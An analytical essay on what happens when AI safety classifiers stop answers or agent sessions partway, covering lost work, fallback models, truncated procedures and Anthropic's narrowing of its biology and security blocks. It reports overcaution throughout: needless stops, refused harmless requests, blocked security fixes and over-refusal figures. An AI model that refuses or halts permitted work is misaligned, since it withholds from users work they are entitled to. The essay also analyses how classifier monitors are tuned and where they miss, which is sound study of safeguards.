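| Total loss if stopped | 4 minutes | 120 minutes |
| **Expected loss** | **About 1 second** | **About 22 minutes** |

The long task has 40 times as many tokens, but the expected time lost is about 1,100 times as large, because a stop is 36 times as likely and wastes 30 times as much time. A stop rate too low to notice in a chat can therefore make an agent impractical for the same expert.

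An engineer may take longer than the assumed 30 minutes to notice a stopped answer. Monitoring software often looks for error codes, but Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful reply, so an alarm based on errors never goes off. In batch processing, a refused request has the status "succeeded". In Anthropic's managed agents, the session goes idle after a refusal, sometimes with the same stop reason as a normal finish. An engineer who starts a task in the evening could find an idle session in the morning and assume the work is done.

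Developers can reduce these losses by having the agent save its work every ten minutes. A stop then destroys about five minutes of work on average, and the expected loss falls from 22 minutes to 12. An alert that cuts the time to notice the stop to one minute lowers the expected loss further, to about 6.5 minutes. If the expert was doing something else while the agent worked, a stop delays the result but doesn't waste an hour of the expert's labour.

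But the formula allows for only one stop. If the agent has to start over and faces the same 18% chance each time, the expected loss is about 27 minutes. The loss could be much higher if something in the task itself triggers the safeguard, since every attempt might then fail. Anthropic warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually results in another refusal. The expert then has to use another model or do the work by hand. By comparison, a backtracking reset causes a delay of only about a second.

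### A weaker answer from a second model

Automatic fallback avoids most of the lost time but can lower the quality of the answer. Anthropic permits Fable 5.1 to fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. The drop in quality may be small on routine questions, since Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on the MedQA medical exam. But experts often pay for the strongest model because their questions are hard, and the difference could matter more on those questions.

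When a second model takes over partway through a streamed answer, Anthropic's system gives it the visible text but not the first model's reasoning. If the first model had worked out a dosing schedule and written up half of it, the second would have to reconstruct the calculation from that half.

After a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker second model for about an hour, which may cover the rest of the conversation. This keeps customers from repeatedly paying for attempts that would probably fail, and it makes sense if the whole conversation is about a restricted subject. But after a false alarm, the expert may get weaker answers to several questions that the first model would have answered in full. The routing isn't guaranteed, so the conversation can also return to the first model without notice.

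Falling back to a second model can also fail. If that model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal. An agent's tools may also call models, and those calls need a separate fallback setting. If the developer forgets to set it, a refusal in one of those calls has no fallback, even when the main conversation does.

### Procedures that lack their final steps

An incomplete procedure can be more dangerous than none, because the safety steps often come last. Suppose a chemist asks how to use a reagent that reacts violently with water. The full answer ends with how to neutralise the leftover reagent. If the answer stops before then, the chemist has instructions for creating the hazard but not for removing it. Similarly, a procedure for testing malware may begin by switching off a computer's defences and end by restoring the system from a clean copy.

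No study appears to have measured the harm caused by procedures that stop partway, so the case for it rests on argument. Such harm would probably be rare among experts. A trained chemist knows that leftover reagent needs treatment, would probably read the whole procedure before starting, and can see that the text has ended abruptly. The risk is greater for a student, or in an application that displays the partial answer without marking it as incomplete.

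Stopping an agent partway is more worrying because agents act as they go. If a safeguard stops an agent after it has switched off a firewall to run a test but before it switches the firewall back on, the system stays exposed until somebody notices, and the idle session may look like a finished one. A refusal at the outset would have wasted less time and left the firewall on.

Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output. This reduces the risk from truncated instructions, but the expert also loses whatever was useful in them. Discarding the output doesn't help if the user has already read it or an agent has already acted on it. It is sensible to have the model put safety and clean-up steps before hazardous ones, and to give an agent's software a way to restore the system without the model.

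### How people react to refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of refusals by Zheng and colleagues, is useful evidence on how users feel about getting less than they asked for. The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and each person judged eight replies, for a total of 3,840 judgments. The requests covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. Participants were told to judge the replies as if they had a harmless motive for half of the requests and a harmful one for the rest.

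GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply to each request in advance. The participants rated them on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration:

| Reply | What it does | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely | Best, and the baseline for the others |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without saying that anything is missing | Less than half the fall in positive ratings that direct refusal caused |
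| Refusal with an explanation | Declines and gives a reason | Between partial compliance and direct refusal |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | Between partial compliance and direct refusal |
| Direct refusal | Declines in a few words | Worst, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again |

Explaining a refusal worked slightly better than redirecting the user, particularly in making the system seem transparent. How well a reply matched the participant's expectations mattered much more than the user's motive, which made little difference overall.

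The mild reaction to partial compliance in this study can't be assumed to hold for answers cut off midway. Partial compliance here means a reply that ends normally, so a participant may not notice what it leaves out, whereas an answer that stops mid-sentence is obviously incomplete. It has also led the user to expect a full answer, and since expectations mattered so much in the study, the disappointment could be worse than after a refusal in the first line. Some users would still be glad to have the first half. The study included no interrupted answers, so it can't settle this.

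The participants also had little at stake. They role-played a motive, saw one reply to each request and had no work that depended on it. A vague answer may seem pleasant enough there, but a toxicologist who needs a dose can't use it. To measure reactions to unwarranted stops, researchers could give specialists real tasks and add a sixth kind of reply, a good answer that breaks off halfway. The researchers should record both whether the specialists finish their tasks and how satisfied they are.

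### What customers and defenders report

Anthropic seems to have lost some goodwill among its customers because its safeguards interrupt legitimate work. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of safety interventions. This is one person's account, and it doesn't include how many customers left. A routing company also benefits when customers use several providers.

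Anthropic evidently considered the complaints worth addressing. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, alongside the 85% reduction for biology. Both figures cover all interventions, and the starting level was not stated for either.

The potential loss is easier to see for people who defend computer systems. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla's Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which the team then fixed. When Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested the model on its own code, the model could combine several minor bugs into a more serious attack and write code to check whether the attack worked.

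The article is about a government order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone, a much greater loss than an occasional stopped answer. But it shows what a defender could lose if a safeguard interrupts the wrong step. Anthropic's classifiers may block code written to test a flaw. A defender whose answer stops there would have a list of possible flaws without knowing which ones an attacker could use.

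Individual complaints describe such losses but can't show how common they are, since people who had no trouble rarely write about it. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) relays two complaints from the launch of Fable 5. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, found that asking for secure code got him a weaker model. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude refused to read another AI agent's code during an incident investigation.

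The complaint closest to an unwarranted stop comes from techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026). A software engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for simple security improvements in a product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and the engineer told it to go ahead, but a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer could apply for an exemption, but objected to waiting several business days, handing over identity documents and giving up protections against data retention. Recovering could take a minute if the engineer writes the line by hand, or most of a week if the work waits for approval.

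## How far can unwarranted stops be reduced without letting harmful answers through?

Developers can probably remove most stops on plainly harmless questions at little risk. Dual-use questions are harder, because an answer that helps a toxicologist may also help a poisoner, and how far to go depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the estimated probability that an answer is harmful, C_stop the cost of stopping a harmless answer, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Stopping costs (1 − *p*) × C_stop on average, since it is a mistake only if the answer was harmless. Continuing costs *p* × C_miss on average. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

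*p* > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss)

If letting a harmful answer through is 1,000 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, the threshold for stopping is a 1 in 1,001 chance that the answer is harmful, or about 0.1%. A system that follows this rule will stop an answer that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless.

### Same error rates, different policies

Suppose a developer can choose between two settings for a classifier, and 100 of every million requests are harmful:

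| Setting | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers stopped | Harmful answers missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 1% | 5 | About 10,000 |
| Lenient | 85% | 0.1% | 15 | About 1,000 |

The strict setting blocks ten more harmful answers than the lenient one but causes about 9,000 more needless stops, or 900 for each extra harmful answer blocked. Someone who thinks a missed harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless stop will prefer the lenient setting, and someone who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad will prefer the strict one. They can agree on every number in the table, so measuring the error rates more precisely wouldn't settle their disagreement.

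Evidence can still narrow the disagreement about C_miss and C_stop. C_miss should include only the harm that the answer adds. If textbooks already contain the same information, the answer adds almost no harm, however alarming the subject. C_stop should include losses that users never report, such as a line of research that a biologist drops.

The rule also compares stopping now with never stopping, whereas a monitor can let the answer run for another sentence and check again. If the answer has revealed nothing dangerous yet, waiting does little harm and provides more evidence. The threshold for *p* should therefore be higher early in an answer than the formula suggests. This would help with the answer about nerve-agent antidotes, which looks most suspicious before it reaches the treatment.

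### How Anthropic narrowed its biology block

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier fired, the system sent the request to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Claude Opus 5.

In its August account of the decision, Anthropic writes that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Legitimate and dangerous research can also look alike. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers exploit this resemblance to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The company expected many false positives but accepted them because refining the classifier first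 would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Anthropic classifies biology requests as clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign or clearly benign. It intends to block the first two, and also blocks some very likely benign requests as a safety margin. This margin was very wide at launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

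Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's *constitution*, the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. It then confirmed that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

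Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The pharmacology student may therefore get an explanation of antidotes from Fable 5, but the toxicologist's request to compare oximes will probably go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

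### What the 85% leaves open

Anthropic's August account applies the 85% reduction to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second description, the overall reduction could be much smaller. Suppose the launch classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 700 on benign elementary questions and 300 on professional research. If only the elementary group fell by 85%, 405 fallbacks would remain, an overall reduction of about 60%.

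The 85% reduction in fallbacks reported for August doesn't show how many of the removed fallbacks were mistakes. A classifier that dropped 85% of its flags at random would produce the same reduction. The figure also combines fallbacks that happen before the model writes any text with those that happen mid-answer, so unwarranted stops may have fallen by more or less than 85%.

The more important gap is that Anthropic reports no miss rate for either version of the classifier. It says only that its check found the revised version still "generally" fires on dangerous research. Suppose the revision removed 8,500 needless interventions for each additional harmful answer it let through. That would be worthwhile to someone who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a needless intervention, but not to someone who considers it 10,000 times as bad.

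Anthropic could fill this gap by running both classifiers on the same harmful requests and publishing both miss rates. Biologists could also review a random sample of the requests that no longer trigger a fallback. Reliably distinguishing a 6% miss rate from a 5% one would take about 8,000 harmful requests per classifier if each had a separate test set, and fewer if both used the same set.

The figure for computer security is similarly hard to interpret. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives, but elsewhere describes the change as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the fall comes from a change of policy, since users are now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, though not to develop ways to exploit them. If 40 of every 100 interventions used to concern finding vulnerabilities, the new policy alone would remove those 40,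 and better classification would account for only 20 of the 60 removed. Those 40 were correct under the old policy, so it is questionable to count them as false positives.

Anthropic still sends penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs to its Opus models. It also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in security because the model is more capable there. A developer may therefore have to improve its classifiers just to keep the rate of needless stops from rising as its models get stronger.

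### Near misses and second checks

Anthropic's detailed list of harmless uses is a large-scale version of training on *near misses*, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Xue and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggest that such examples can greatly reduce mistaken refusals. For models that backtrack, developers could add the preference pair that Zhang and colleagues left out, in which a safe answer is preferred to the same answer with a needless reset.

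Near misses help only when harmless and harmful requests differ in their text. The toxicologist and a poisoner could send the same question about oximes, word for word. The developer can label it harmless, so that both get an answer, or harmful, so that neither does. Attackers can also copy the wording of permitted requests. No list of harmless uses will cover every specialty.

A system can also run a second check on each flagged answer before stopping it. *PGuard* describes a system in which a monitor that uses little compute scores all text and passes only flagged text to a separate model that reasons about it. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers use a similar arrangement. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of harmless answers and 98% of harmful ones, and the second model confirms 10% of the harmless flags and 97% of the harmful ones. Together they stop 0.5% of harmless answers and still catch about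 95% of harmful ones.

This arithmetic can be too optimistic, because the only harmless answers the second model checks are those the first has wrongly flagged. The same words may trigger both models, so a second model that wrongly flags just 1% of ordinary harmless answers might wrongly flag 40% of these. The pair would then stop 2% of harmless answers. The second model also can't catch harmful answers that the first missed.

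A second check might be most useful if it read the whole answer. After an alarm, the system could stop showing new text while the model finishes the answer, then have the second model judge it. Li and colleagues' classifiers raised far fewer false alarms on complete answers than on answers still being written. The user would have to wait, perhaps for a minute or more if the answer is long. The method also works poorly for agents, which often can't continue until they see the result of an action that the system is holding back.

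### Options between a full answer and a stop

A system doesn't have to choose between giving the whole answer and stopping. It can hand the request to a weaker model, or give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details. Let *a* be the share of the answer's value that an honest user loses under such a compromise, and *b* the share of the harm that a malicious user can still do. The average costs are:

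- full answer: *p* × C_miss
- stop: (1 − *p*) × C_stop
- compromise: (1 − *p*) × *a* × C_stop + *p* × *b* × C_miss

The compromise is the cheapest option when

*a* / (1 − *b*) < [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [C_miss / C_stop] < (1 − *a*) / *b*

Some value of *p* satisfies both inequalities only if *a* + *b* is less than 1, which means the compromise must remove a larger share of the harm than of the honest user's benefit.

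Suppose a fallback answer loses an honest user 30% of the value and still lets a malicious user do 10% of the harm, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The fallback is then the best choice when *p* is between about 0.03% and 0.7%. Users whose requests have a risk between 0.1% and 0.7% benefit, because the system would otherwise have stopped their answers. Users whose requests have a risk between 0.03% and 0.1% get a weaker answer instead of a full one. Adding a fallback can therefore justify more interventions, although each one does less damage.

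The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of how much performance a fallback model can preserve. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. If all of those had failed, the overall rate would have been about 19.3%. Assuming the diverted tasks were as hard as the rest, the fallback recovered about three quarters of the passes that would have been lost. The diverted tasks may have been slightly easier, because Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled itself.

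The same article reports that without a fallback, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, an Opus model finished the work on most other benchmarks when the safeguards intervened, but no fallback was available on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, so the affected tasks scored zero.

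Users also need to know when they are getting a weaker answer, or they may trust it as much as one from the stronger model. Anthropic had planned hidden limits on Fable 5's help with developing language models, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

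A safe partial answer works best when the dangerous part is separate from the part the user needs. The student asking about antidotes loses almost nothing if the answer leaves out how to make a nerve agent, but the toxicologist wants the comparison that a cautious system would withhold. If she loses 90% of the value (*a* = 0.90) and a malicious reader can still do 15% of the harm (*b* = 0.15), *a* + *b* is 1.05, and the system should either answer her in full or stop. An attacker may also combine partial answers from many conversations, so their combined harm can exceed the estimate for any one reply.

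### When the mix of requests changes

A system with a fallback has to decide which requests to divert, and a rule that works on familiar requests may fail on new ones. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines this problem in *safety routers*, programs that choose which of several models should answer each request. Its main data are 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Bhatti and Vaddina built a router that predicts from the text of a request how likely each model is to answer harmfully. They tested it once on a random split of the requests, so it had trained on requests from the same categories, and once on categories absent from its training data.

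On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the router's predictions scored 0.86 on familiar categories and 0.65 on new ones. The researchers first compared the router with a service that always uses one model, chosen in hindsight because it did best on the test data. The router's rate of harmful answers was 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower than that model's on familiar categories, but 3.6 to 8.2 points higher on new ones.

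Comparing the router with the model picked in hindsight is unfair to the router, since nobody running a service knows in advance which model will do best. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much better the hindsight pick did than the model a developer would have picked from the training data. The difference was 0.3 to 3.0 points on familiar categories and 4.5 to 11.3 on new ones. Compared with the developer's pick instead, the router did slightly better on average on new categories but only tied in the typical case, because tuning had mostly trained it to send every request to the same model. Routing each request separately was therefore worthwhile when the mix of requests stayed stable, but had little value when new categories appeared.

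The effect was large in only one of the seven collections that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, and much of it there came from a single category, copyright. They also measured harmful answers rather than needless stops, so their study supports careful testing more than it supports a prediction about Fable 5. An evaluator should fix a classifier's threshold before seeing the test results and test the classifier on whole subjects left out of its training. If Anthropic measured the 85% mainly on the kinds of question its new rules describe, the improvement could be smaller in specialties the rules don't cover.

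The choice of fallback model matters too. Among the 44 models, the one with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. If a developer picks a fallback only for its safety, it may also refuse the harmless request that the first model stopped answering.

### Verified access for professionals

Better reading of the text can't help the toxicologist much, because her question is dual-use however well a system understands it. Verified access adds information about who is asking. Suppose 1 in 200 anonymous requests for her comparison comes from someone who intends harm. Then *p* is 0.5%, which is above the 0.1% threshold, and the system stops the answer. If harmful intent is 20 times rarer among people whose identity and employer have been checked, *p* falls to 0.025%, and she gets the answer under the same threshold.

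Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biological research. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, so a verified biologist doesn't have to accept a weaker model. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic's more recent *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as available to vetted organisations through the company's verification programs.

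In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access for security professionals with three tiers. Anthropic requires a paid plan but does not require verification for everyday secure development. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

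These programs leave many legitimate users out. A student, an independent researcher or a small hospital may not qualify, and an expert with an urgent question can't wait for approval. Cheap access also doesn't give users permission to do the work. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions on August 27, three weeks after the company said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

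Credentials don't establish a user's intent either. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic published in September on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. These cases are weak evidence of how common misuse is among scientists, but they suggest that checking only qualifications would be too weak a safeguard. A trained biologist can also do more with a dangerous answer than an amateur can, so verification may lower *p* while raising C_miss. If C_miss rose twentyfold for verified users, the increase would cancel the benefit in the toxicologist's example. Monitoring verified users and limiting each one to the subjects their work requires would reduce this problem.

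### Should developers block broadly?

The main argument for a broad block is that a biological attack could kill a very large number of people and nobody could undo it. Developers also know little about how often attackers try to use their models or how well they disguise their requests. A broad block protects against errors in developers' estimates of both. When Fable 5 launched, the block also let programmers and other users have the model sooner, while most people with biology questions could still get answers from a weaker one.

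But a large enough C_miss can justify blocking anything, so the argument holds only if the block actually prevents harm. Refusing to explain mitochondria prevents almost none, because biology textbooks already explain them. Broad blocks in biology can also lead to deaths by delaying people who develop vaccines and antidotes. The risk of catastrophe is a much better reason to block dangerous procedures and questions close to them than to block the whole subject.

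Critics of broad blocking can also cite Wintermute and colleagues' agent tests, in which the safeguards burdened honest researchers and still let many hidden dangers through.

The best counterargument comes from the same tests, in which the stricter systems also refused more of the hazardous tasks. Whether that added protection justified the many unwarranted refusals depends on how much harm it prevented, which the tests didn't measure. For elementary questions it probably didn't, and Anthropic's revision of its own rules suggests that the company agrees. For virology and toxicology, the answer depends on C_miss, which is still disputed. A developer that wants to keep blocking questions in those fields should publish its estimate of C_miss along with its miss rates.
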